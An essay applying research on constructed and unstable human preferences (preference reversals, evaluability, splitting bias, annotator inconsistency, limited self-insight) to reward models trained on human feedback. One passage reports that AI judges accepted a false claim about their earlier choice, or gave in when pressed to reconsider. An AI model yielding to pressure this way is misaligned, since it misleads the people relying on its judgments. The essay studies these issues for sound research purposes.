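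Their explanation is that people who set a price start with the amount they could win, which is already in dollars, and lower it too little to allow for the odds. A choice has no such starting point. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, the amounts to lose affected only choices, and the amounts to win affected only prices. This is a problem for recovering one set of weights by averaging over formats, because the two formats drew on different attributes.

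The reversals also appeared outside the laboratory. Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). Of the gamblers who chose the safer bet in one typical pair, 87 percent set a higher selling price on the other bet. Slovic also describes a later study that traced 90 percent of reversals to the change of procedure and only 10 percent to circular preferences. In another study, the rate of reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent when the prizes were things like a dinner for two instead of money. An attribute seems to gain weight when people respond in the same units. By analogy, asking annotators to count an answer's errors would probably make countable errors matter more.

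### Choosing and matching

Setting a price is a case of matching, in which a person adjusts one option until it is exactly as attractive as another. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed the prominence effect, in which the most important attribute has more weight in choice than in matching. Slovic recounts one of their problems, in which road safety Programme X saved more lives than Programme Y but cost more per life saved. When people were asked to choose, 67 percent chose X.

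Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in so that the programmes were equally attractive. Their answers imply which programme they should prefer in the original problem. For example, someone who thinks X would match Y at a cost of $40 million should prefer Y when X costs $55 million, as it did originally. Only 4 percent gave answers that implied a preference for X.

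Tversky and his co-authors suggest that when people choose, they tend to take whichever option is better on the most important attribute, a rule that is easy to apply and defend. In matching, people have to work out how much of one attribute is worth how much of another. Fischer and Hawkins extended the finding in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (1993). When people judged how strongly they preferred one option, their answers resembled choices, whereas ratings fell between choice and matching.

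Developers often combine ratings and choices. ArmoRM, for example, takes its attribute scores from ratings and its weights from choices. If correctness is the prominent attribute, an annotator could give it a weight of 0.5 when choosing between A and B but 0.4 when rating them. The annotator would then choose A but give B the higher rating.

### Judging together and singly

A reversal can occur even when everyone answers on the same scale. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students how much they would pay for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, while those who saw only one offered more for the one that looked new. The difference among students who saw only one was not significant by itself (p = 0.1), but the reversal was.

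Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. The easy attribute therefore dominates when people see one option at a time (separate evaluation), and the hard one gains influence when they see the options side by side (joint evaluation).

Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, describe a test of this explanation with 202 students and two CD players. One player had less sound distortion (0.003 percent against 0.01 percent) but held 5 discs, while the other held 20. All the students knew that less distortion was better. Some also learned that most players on the market ranged from 0.002 to 0.012 percent. The table shows how much the students would pay on average.

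| | Better sound, 5 discs | More distortion, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Seen together, no range given | $228 | $204 |
| Seen singly, no range given | $212 | $256 |
| Seen together, range given | $222 | $186 |
| Seen singly, range given | $222 | $177 |

Adding one sentence about the range removed the reversal. A related study shows that a score can have little effect on people's judgments when they don't know its range. Students rated a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on an unfamiliar exam. With no information about the exam, their average rating was 5.13 for an applicant who scored 1,100 and 5.84 for one who scored 1,400. When they knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the averages were 3.04 and 8.30.

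When people evaluate options separately, they can even favor one that is worse in every way that matters. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dishes valued a set of 24 intact dishes more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact ones and a few broken pieces. When people saw both sets together, they preferred the larger one.

An annotator who reads only Answer A may not notice what it leaves out. The gaps are obvious next to Answer B, so completeness should gain weight in a side-by-side comparison. The prominence effect works in the other direction if correctness matters most, so a developer would have to measure the net effect. Annotators usually compare two answers, but users usually read only one. A reward model trained on comparisons may therefore reward thoroughness that users would not notice, though they might still benefit from it.

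People's choices also depend on which other options are available. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) studies consumers who are unsure how to weigh two attributes. Adding a third brand that is clearly worse than one of the original two, but not clearly worse than the other, makes people more likely to choose the brand that beats it. People also tend to choose a brand more often when a new competitor makes it the middle option. Simonson argues that people pick the option with the best reasons behind it, and "it beats that one on everything" is a good reason. Both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others. When annotators rank several answers and must explain the ranking, a third answer might change how they order the first two, which a weighted sum with fixed weights can't reproduce.

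### Ranges and splits

Two further effects concern the weights that people state, and so bear directly on rubrics. One involves the range of an attribute. Decision analysts often rescale each attribute so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. The weight then represents the value of moving across the whole range:

$$W_k = v_k \times (\text{best}_k - \text{worst}_k)$$

Here *v_k* is the value of one point. If the range doubles, the weight should double relative to the others.

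Suppose a point of correctness is worth 0.5 and a point of completeness 0.3. In a batch of answers where correctness runs from 3 to 9 and completeness from 5 to 9, the ranges are worth 3.0 and 1.2, so correctness should get two and a half times the weight. Then the AI system improves, and correctness runs only from 7 to 9. Its range is now worth 1.0, less than that of completeness. An expert who still calls correctness two and a half times as important has unintentionally tripled the value of each point of correctness.

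In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber found that people adjusted their weights to the range less than the theory requires. The shortfall was smaller when the researchers derived the weights by regression than when people stated ratios of importance directly. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports experiments in which directly stated importance weights were insensitive to range. A developer can avoid the rescaling by keeping every score on a fixed scale, but an expert who writes "correctness: 50 percent" still has some range in mind, which may differ from the range of the answers the rubric will score.

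Range also influences what people buy, so this is more than a failure of reporting. *Range Dependent Attribute Weighting Consumer Choice* (2022) describes a laboratory experiment with high- and low-quality versions of several products. Price increases that widened the range of prices led to more purchases, as though each dollar mattered less against a wider range. The effect amounted to about 17 percent of what the average participant would pay. Someone who keeps the same stated weight when a range widens is also giving each unit less value, so the stated weights may be wrong by the standard of decision theory and still reflect something about how people choose.

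The other effect comes from dividing an attribute into parts. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weight three objectives described by a total of three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more total weight to the objectives described in more detail. Methods that derived the weights from holistic judgments reduced the effect somewhat but did not remove it.

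With equal weights, the effect comes from arithmetic alone. B already leads when the three criteria count equally. Suppose the rubric's writer splits completeness into "covers the main points" and "covers the exceptions", and each answer gets its old completeness score on both.

| | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity | Score for A | Score for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three criteria | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6.67 | 7.33 | B by 0.67 |
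| Completeness split in two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 6.25 | 7.75 | B by 1.5 |
| Correctness split in two | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 7.25 | 7.00 | A by 0.25 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, splitting completeness raises B's expected win rate from 66 to 82 percent, while splitting correctness makes A the winner. Both shifts happen without anyone changing their opinion of either answer or of what matters. An author who lists four ways for an answer to be incomplete and only one way for it to be wrong accidentally makes completeness dominant.

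Asking people for weights solves only part of the problem. According to *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, people may start from equal weights and adjust them too little. Suppose an expert believes completeness deserves a weight of 0.3 but adjusts only halfway from an equal split. With three criteria, the expert starts at 0.33 and ends at about 0.32. If completeness is split into two parts, making four criteria, each part starts at 0.25 and should get 0.15 but ends at 0.20, so completeness gets 0.40 in total. A sensible precaution is to weight completeness as a whole first, then divide its weight among the parts.

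*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* found, however, that splitting an attribute could lower its weight as well as raise it. The paper suggests that the numbers people give mostly reflect the order of importance and only partly how much attributes differ in importance, and that forcing weights to sum to one adds further distortions. The evidence is fairly old. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) found that most research on biases in this kind of decision analysis was then 15 to 30 years old.

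### When the leaning changes the scores

In 2004 Dan Simon, Daniel Krawczyk and Keith Holyoak reported that attribute scores, as well as the weights, can change during a decision. People choosing between job offers rated the features of the jobs and the importance of each feature. As they came to favour one offer, the features that supported it came to seem better or more important, and those that counted against it seemed worse or less important. Psychologists call these changes coherence shifts. Simon (2007) relates them to the wider finding that people are often unsure of their preferences and change them while deciding.

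The proposed mechanism is constraint satisfaction. As in a weighted sum, the attributes influence the verdict, but the emerging verdict also influences how people judge the attributes. A good salary makes a job more attractive, and as the job becomes more attractive, salary seems more important. This continues until the judgments support one another and stop changing.

Suppose a reader begins with weights of 0.5 on correctness, 0.3 on completeness and 0.2 on a third criterion, which put A ahead by 0.1. As the reader leans towards A, the weight on correctness rises to 0.6 and the weight on completeness falls to 0.2, so A now leads by 0.8. If the reader had leaned towards B instead, those two weights might have moved to 0.4 each, putting B ahead by 0.6. In either case, a developer who asks for the weights afterwards will find that they fit the choice very well, partly because the reader had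 already begun to choose and the weights shifted to match.

This goes further than the halo effect because the importance of the attributes changes too, and the change begins before people reach a verdict. Asking annotators for the part scores first therefore offers only limited protection, since they can start to favour an answer while still scoring it. If the finding carries over to AI answers, the part scores, which a structured reward model treats as causes of the verdict, are partly effects of it.

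### Are there stable preferences underneath?

The economist Charles Plott has been on both sides of this argument. In 1979 he and David Grether set out to discredit the work on preference reversals, as far as it applied to economics. They drew up thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, including the chance that people behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They added monetary incentives and let participants say they were indifferent, but to their surprise the reversals remained.

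Plott nevertheless proposed in 1996 that people have stable preferences and discover them. On this view, people answer unfamiliar questions impulsively at first. With practice, feedback and something at stake, they find out what they want and begin to choose consistently. The usual experiment, in which students answer hypothetical questions once, would then test them before they had learned anything. Some of the best evidence for this view is in Slovic's own review, which reports that two teams eventually eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

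Practice can also make people's weights more stable without penalties. Leisti and Häkkinen (2017), in *Learning to Decide with and without Reasoning*, had students compare versions of photographs that differed slightly in blur, noise, colour or brightness, and measured stability by counting circular choices, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Preferences grew more stable with experience as the students' attribute weights settled. Explaining their choices did not help the students at first, but it helped them learn.

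Itamar Simonson, who had demonstrated the compromise effect, later defended what he called inherent preferences, dispositions that exist before anyone asks about them and may become apparent only when a person experiences the thing itself. Someone can have no opinion about a kind of food they have never tried and still be certain to like it. Simonson thought that research on construction had made preferences look more arbitrary than they are, and the experiments above partly support him. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately paired bets of almost equal value (the two in the example differ by one cent), where a small change in weights is most likely to reverse a preference. Participants usually wanted more money, more lives saved and less distortion however the experimenter asked, but how much of one they would give up for another varied.

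Better measurement also supports the view that preferences are more than products of the question. Telling people the range of distortion removed the preference reversal with CD players, and regression reduced the bias in stated weights. If preferences were only products of the question, it would be hard to explain why some questions produce more consistent answers than others.

The market results have another explanation. A person who chooses one bet and puts a higher price on the other can become consistent by changing either the choice or the price, and either change avoids a penalty for inconsistency. In their third experiment, which used real payoffs, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had reversed. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after seeing how the experimenter could use their answers to keep taking their points indefinitely,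 and two refused to change anything. The nine who changed an answer became more consistent, but that doesn't show that they had found a preference they already held.

A better test would be to start two groups in different formats, give both plenty of experience, and see whether their weights converge. They should converge if people discover their preferences. If people construct their preferences, each group may instead settle near the weights its first format suggested and then apply them consistently. The photograph study shows that weights settle, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

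Plott's view fits judgments that people make repeatedly and whose consequences they experience. A programmer who uses an AI system every day learns whether short answers save time or cause mistakes, and probably develops stable priorities. Simonson's view fits qualities that people recognise when they encounter them, such as a pleasant tone or a clear explanation, even if they couldn't have said beforehand how much these mattered.

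The idea that people construct their preferences when asked fits best where they must trade off things they have never had to compare and never learn how the decision turned out. In one study that Slovic describes, people chose between better air quality and a computer upgrade, and also put a cash value on each. Forty-one percent chose the cleaner air but put a higher value on the computer. An annotator faces a similar choice when deciding whether three mistakes in an essay on an unfamiliar subject are worse than two missing arguments, and won't have to rely on the essay afterwards. Annotators may well become consistent after a few thousand comparisons under the same guidelines, but the guidelines will have helped form their weights.

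## How stable is the human feedback that reward models are trained on?

Comparing two AI answers differs from pricing a bet or choosing a dictionary, so annotators might be more consistent than the people in those experiments. Researchers have started to test this, mostly by asking the same person the same question twice.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the field has spent years working out how to combine annotators' responses but has hardly asked whether those responses are preferences. They distinguish four kinds of response. A genuine preference reflects something the annotator values and tends to recur when the question is repeated. A constructed preference, of the kind Slovic described, still carries partial information. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but must respond. A measurement artifact comes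 from a failure of the procedure, for instance when an annotator misunderstands the task.

To tell these apart, they propose checking whether a person's responses are consistent over time and across equivalent wordings, orders of presentation, and items that involve the same value. These checks don't detect when annotators interpret the same word differently, which matters for any model with named attributes. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass every check while scoring different things.

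Ghafouri and colleagues applied the checks on time and wording to two public datasets. In PRISM people score chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a prompt is, both on scales up to 100. The researchers looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent) were inconsistent. They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56 percent of their pairs. Both PRISM figures can be right only if annotators with few pairs were much less consistent than those with many, so the 56 percent rests on little data.

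In 44 of the PRISM cases where an annotator's ratings were inconsistent, the prompt and answer were identical each time. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model; the answer can be read as balanced or evasive. The researchers distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences partly by whether the content gives anyone a reason to have an opinion, so their finding that trivial content produced only non-attitudes is close to true by definition.

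The most practically important finding is that the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms. The less consistent half of the annotators were also more lenient, rating prompts 13.19 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points, although the abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of filtering.

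The consistent annotators may not have been the better ones. A severe rater who gives almost every prompt 95 or more has little room to be inconsistent, and so can look reliable without having thought very hard. Filtering for consistency may then remove people who use the whole scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### Swapped choices

Psychologists who study choice blindness ask people to choose between two faces, secretly swap the chosen face for the other, and ask them why they chose it. Most people do not notice the swap, and many explain in detail why they preferred a face they had rejected. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with AI answers. Fifty online annotators each compared 20 pairs. After half of the choices, Wu showed them their selected answer on a new page and asked them to justify it. Four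 times per person, Wu instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that identified it as the annotator's choice.

Annotators raised no objection in 91 percent of the 200 swaps. One annotator who did not object had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but praised the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate" when shown it.

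The result has several limits. The sample was small, at 50 people, and the 200 trials are not independent because each person contributed four. The page did not label the answers A and B or show them side by side, so annotators had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the annotator said so, but some written justifications described the original choice, and 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation.

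A missed swap also does not show that there was no preference. A reader can pick the better of two answers for good reasons and forget a moment later which one it was. The website recorded each choice before the swap, so the manipulation did not change any labels. The missed swaps cast more doubt on using written justifications to check labels than on the labels themselves. Wu also reports more direct evidence about the labels, which is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing ones only 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

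Replacing the annotators with AI judges created other problems. Wu calmly told fifteen language models that they had chosen the opposite answer to the one they had given. Nine almost never accepted this, but some of the fifteen seem to have relied on rereading their earlier reasoning. When Wu left that reasoning out, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. When Wu instead pressed the models to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4 percent of the time.

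### What bad labels do to a reward model

Wu also trained reward models on labels that had been deliberately corrupted. The labels came from about 161,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, rather than from the swap experiment, and Wu reversed a random share of them. With 10 percent reversed, the smaller of two reward models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on held-out comparisons. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving once Wu had reversed about 16 percent of the labels, or 33 percent for the larger model.

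The Bradley-Terry formula explains why accuracy hides this. If someone reverses 20 percent of the labels at random, an answer with a two-point lead, which should win 88 percent of comparisons, appears to win

$$0.88 \times 0.8 + 0.12 \times 0.2 \approx 0.73$$

which corresponds to a lead of one point. The lead has halved but the winner is the same, and accuracy counts only winners.

To find out whether the lost signal mattered, Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers and judged the picks with a model trained on the undamaged labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and it disappeared at 50 percent, because labels reversed half the time contain no information. Even at 50 percent, the reward model's own scores kept rising with the number of candidates, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

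The effect also depended on which labels Wu reversed. Reversing the 30 percent of pairs with the widest score gaps changed 23 percent of the smaller model's verdicts. Reversing the 30 percent with the narrowest gaps, whose labels are most likely to flip when the weights shift, changed 40 percent.

### The same question, days later

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers asked 87 people to compare answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, where one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The figure was 74 percent where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59 percent where they had called it "slightly better". Ten people are too few to establish how stable such labels are, but the result led the researchers to keep only the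 strong preferences for their reward model. This makes the data cleaner but removes the comparisons in which the weights determine which answer is preferred.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that experts comparing AI research reports agreed on 71.4 percent of pairs, and treats this figure as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on the labels. That bound is probably too low. Suppose each expert independently picks the generally favoured report with probability 0.827. Two experts would then agree 71.4 percent of the time (0.827² + 0.173²), but a model that always picked the favoured report would match 82.7 percent of the labels. The bound is 71.4 percent only if the experts agree completely on some pairs and choose at random on the rest.

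Annotators answer some questions much more consistently. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale. When pairs were repeated with the answers in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. A one-point allowance is generous on a five-point scale, and the task was also easier, since judging similarity does not require deciding which differences matter more.

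The most thorough repeat studies concern a moral choice. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session. In the larger study, with 52 people in the analysis, participants made their usual choice at least 99 percent of the time on three easy pairs and 86 to 88 percent of the time on three contested ones. Haste does not seem to explain the inconsistency, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. They were least consistent when the weights fitted to their own choices gave the two patients similar scores.

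Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session's 60 choices. Two models of the same person agreed on an average of 83 percent of all possible comparisons. Sixty choices determine a person's weights only roughly, so some disagreement would appear even if the weights had not changed. To allow for this, the researchers simulated people who followed one fixed rule, and their models agreed on 89 percent. Shifting weights may explain the remaining six-point gap, though simple mistakes would also contribute.

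Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people and found different kinds of change. The steadiest participants relied more and more on the feature they considered most important. The least steady kept using many features and changed the importance of each from session to session. Models trained on an individual's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest, and the least steady group's error rate mostly rose over time. The researchers could not tell whether the steadiest people had thought the problem through or had just grown tired and started looking at one feature. A developer would want to learn from changes caused by careful thought and ignore those caused by fatigue, but both produce the same choices.

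The kidney patients are described in short lists of facts, so participants have little room to misjudge their attributes. Someone reading an essay can change their mind about how correct it is as well as how much correctness matters. Close comparisons of AI answers are therefore likely to be less stable than the kidney choices, and the 59 percent for slight preferences is consistent with this.

### Ratings against rankings

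All of these repeats kept the elicitation format the same, but the classic preference reversals appeared when experimenters changed it. In the first large test of this on AI answers, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) had people rate single answers from 1 to 7 and compare the same answers in pairs. It then checked whether the higher-rated answer had also won the comparison. The two formats disagreed on about 59 percent of 500 pairs.

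That figure, now well known, overstates the conflict. In 45 percent of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2 percent of pairs, about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner. Some of the conflict is also ordinary disagreement between people, because 13 people gave the ratings and 13 others made the comparisons. Isolating the effect of format would require the same people to use both.

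In a smaller check, Bansal and colleagues did vary one thing at a time. Annotators rated both answers side by side on the usual seven-point scale, and the resulting order still differed from that of the separate ratings in 58 percent of cases. This resembles Hsee's contrast between joint and separate evaluation. It is less clear which attributes benefit from each format. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, the annotators who gave ratings favoured the denser answer, and in another, the annotators who compared answers did.

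The choice of format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to select answers. When people evaluated the results by comparison, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the model trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people evaluated by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the model trained on ratings. A developer who tests a reward model in the format used for its training labels will therefore tend to get a favorable result.

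Newer studies of format have mostly used AI judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored answers separately on a ten-point scale. The average gap within a pair was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, and neither gap was statistically significant. When the same models compared the answers directly, they still picked winners, but often picked a different one on another run. A forced choice can thus produce a definite label even when there is almost no difference between the answers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found a more systematic effect, in which direct comparison favoured the more assertive of two equally good answers.

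### Consistent mistakes

Assertiveness also misleads people, and repeating the questions would not reveal this. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer with either authority or hesitation. Crowdworkers marked the answers that contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

| | Crowdworkers found errors in | Researchers found errors in |
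|---|---|---|
| Hesitant answers | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive answers | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers judged the assertive answers the most accurate, although these contained errors about twice as often as the hesitant ones. The researchers knew what they were looking for and do not claim that their own ratings are unbiased, but the difference is large. If most people trust a confident tone, they will agree with one another and with their own earlier ratings, so neither test of consistency will reveal the mistake. Scoring factuality as a separate attribute does not help either, because the factuality score is itself wrong.

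In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written to a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less factually accurate, yet annotators marked them down for factual errors, much as the halo effect would predict. Checking a list of errors first also changed people's overall scores, which tracked those errors more closely than the scores of people who gave only an overall rating.

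### Why more labels do not solve the problem

Developers usually deal with unreliable labels by collecting more of them, which works when the errors are random. Suppose annotators judge Answers A and B from the first section with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so that they prefer A with probability 0.525. If they also press the wrong button 20 percent of the time, A's share of the labels falls to 0.515. A stays ahead at any error rate below one half, so developers can detect the preference by collecting enough labels.

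Weights that depend on the format behave differently. Suppose half the labels come from annotators who make a direct choice and use those weights, and the other half from annotators who give ratings and use 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The ratings favour A with probability 0.354. A developer who pools the labels gets

$$\frac{0.525 + 0.354}{2} \approx 0.44$$

and concludes that people prefer B. With 100 labels the standard error of this estimate is about 0.05, and with 10,000 it is 0.005. The larger sample is precise enough to rule out both 0.525 and 0.354, the only two probabilities with which anyone in the example judged. A reward model fitted to the pooled labels would give B a lead of 0.24, as if annotators put a weight of about 0.45 on correctness, which none of them did.

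A developer cannot identify the mixture from the pooled number either. It would also be 0.44 if every annotator had a 0.44 probability of choosing A, or if 44 percent of them always chose A and the rest always chose B. Repeating questions within each format would be slow, because two labels from the same format agree 52.2 percent of the time in the example, compared with 50.7 percent if everyone had a probability of 0.44. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 4,700 repeated pairs of labels. If the developer has recorded which format each label came from, about 65 labels from each are enough.

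Ghafouri and colleagues discuss a reply from defenders of current practice, who argue that a richer statistical model, with extra terms for annotators and items, could account for such patterns. This seems right for format effects, as long as the developer varies the format, records it, and decides which one should count. For example, if users will read a single answer, there is a case for giving separate ratings more weight than comparisons. But extra terms can't recover a preference that an annotator never had, or correct a trust in confident wording that annotators share in every format.

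## Can people say what they weigh?

Annotators' choices vary with the format and from day to day, so a developer might prefer to ask people directly what they look for in an answer. Many rubrics start from such statements, either an expert's criteria or the reasons annotators give for their choices. But if people sincerely name what they think should influence a sensible reader, instead of what influenced them, the rubric contains a folk theory of how people judge.

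### Reasons that come from theory

In their classic paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed many experiments and concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their evaluations. When people have to explain a judgment, they use assumptions common in their culture to find a plausible cause, then report it as the actual one. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may only have considered why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that no one they strongly disliked was there. To the speaker this feels like introspection. The explanation will often be correct because common assumptions about parties often are, even if the speaker has no direct access to what caused their enjoyment.

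In one of their own studies, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was of the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Unlike knit or sheerness, position on a table is not a plausible reason for liking stockings.

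Another of their studies is closer to the design of a structured reward model. Students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly, then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both versions. Most who saw the warm teacher found these qualities attractive, and most who saw the cold one found them irritating. Students who saw the cold teacher insisted that these qualities had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had lowered the ratings. A model with weights fitted to these students' attribute scores would have reversed cause and effect, and the students' own explanations would have supported the mistake.

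If explanations come from common assumptions, an outsider should be able to explain a judgment as well as the person who made it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a long job application in which they varied five facts about the applicant, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Women read the application, judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, and said how each fact had influenced them. Outsiders who had never seen the application predicted each fact's influence from a short description. On intelligence, where everyone knows what should count, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects and the outsiders' predictions at 0.98. On the other three judgments, the readers' reports did not predict the true effects (correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11), and the outsiders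 did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report should count as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and that people may often have been right to name some other influence as more important than the one under study. Critics have objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of the job-application study found signs that the women did have some access to their own reasoning. That study's design is also a problem, because each woman judged only one applicant. The "true effect" of the spilled coffee was therefore a difference between two groups' averages, and nobody knew how much it had influenced any particular woman.

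### Recovering one person's weights

To check someone's account of their own priorities, a researcher needs many judgments by that person. In policy capturing, the person judges a long series of cases that differ on known attributes, and the researcher uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce the judgments:

$$Y_i = \sum_j \beta_j X_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *Y_i* is the person's judgment of case *i*, *X_ij* is the case's value on attribute *j*, *β_j* is the attribute's weight, and *ε_i* is the part of the judgment that the weighted sum doesn't account for. The researcher can then compare each *β_j* with the weight the person states.

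Regression can recover a reader's weights only if the attributes vary separately. Suppose every answer in a series has the same score for correctness as for completeness. Weights of 0.5 and 0.3 then predict the same judgments as weights of 0.3 and 0.5, so regression cannot show which the reader used. If the two scores are closely correlated but not identical, the weights can be estimated only imprecisely, and a reader who reports their weights correctly may still appear to lack insight.

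The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, whose equation helped to explain why simple sums beat experts, distinguishes the quality people are judging from the cues they use to infer it. People often need these cues because they can't observe the quality directly. A doctor infers an illness from symptoms, and a reader may infer from an essay's names, figures or length that it is well informed.

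*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. On average, a weighted sum of the cues correlated at 0.80 with people's judgments and so accounted for roughly two thirds of the variation. Captured weights are therefore a fair but imperfect check on what people say about themselves. Although the meta-analysis concerns accuracy rather than self-insight, it suggests that people use information that is not on the researchers' list when they have to identify or assess the cues for themselves. In those tasks, *C*, the term for what a judge correctly picks up and the weighted sum misses, averaged 0.13, compared with 0.03 when researchers supplied the values of the cues.

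Early comparisons of stated and captured weights mostly examined how clinical psychologists diagnosed patients and how stockbrokers assessed shares. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed them in 1971 and concluded that self-insight was poor, with serious discrepancies in every study that allowed the comparison. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost all of these studies found some agreement, which was awkward for their theory. They replied that psychologists and brokers learn during training how much each indicator should count, and so could have stated accurate weights before seeing any cases. To test this, a researcher could ask brokers what weights a colleague uses. If a broker's answer about the colleague predicts the broker's own weights as well as the broker's self-report does, the broker has shown knowledge of the profession but no special self-knowledge.

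*The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992) is among the papers that support a middle position, in which self-insight is real but partial and depends on how researchers measure it. Instead of asking people for their weights, researchers can test whether people recognise them. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included those of other doctors. They were no better at identifying the policy they had stated than the one researchers had derived statistically from their decisions. We would expect doctors to recognise their stated policy more easily if it directly reported something they already knew. But similarity between the two policies could also explain the result.

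### A hundred choices from a table

In older studies, researchers usually assumed that everyone adds up all the attributes, so they could mistake a simple strategy for poor insight. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, avoided this by fitting several possible strategies to each person's choices. In three of their five studies, 723 people each made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. Each option was described by nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then stated how much they had cared about each attribute. In the other two studies, 421 observers each saw all of one participant's choices and tried to work out that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy.

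The table shows the average correlation between the weights people stated and the weights that best fitted the choices.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without those who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
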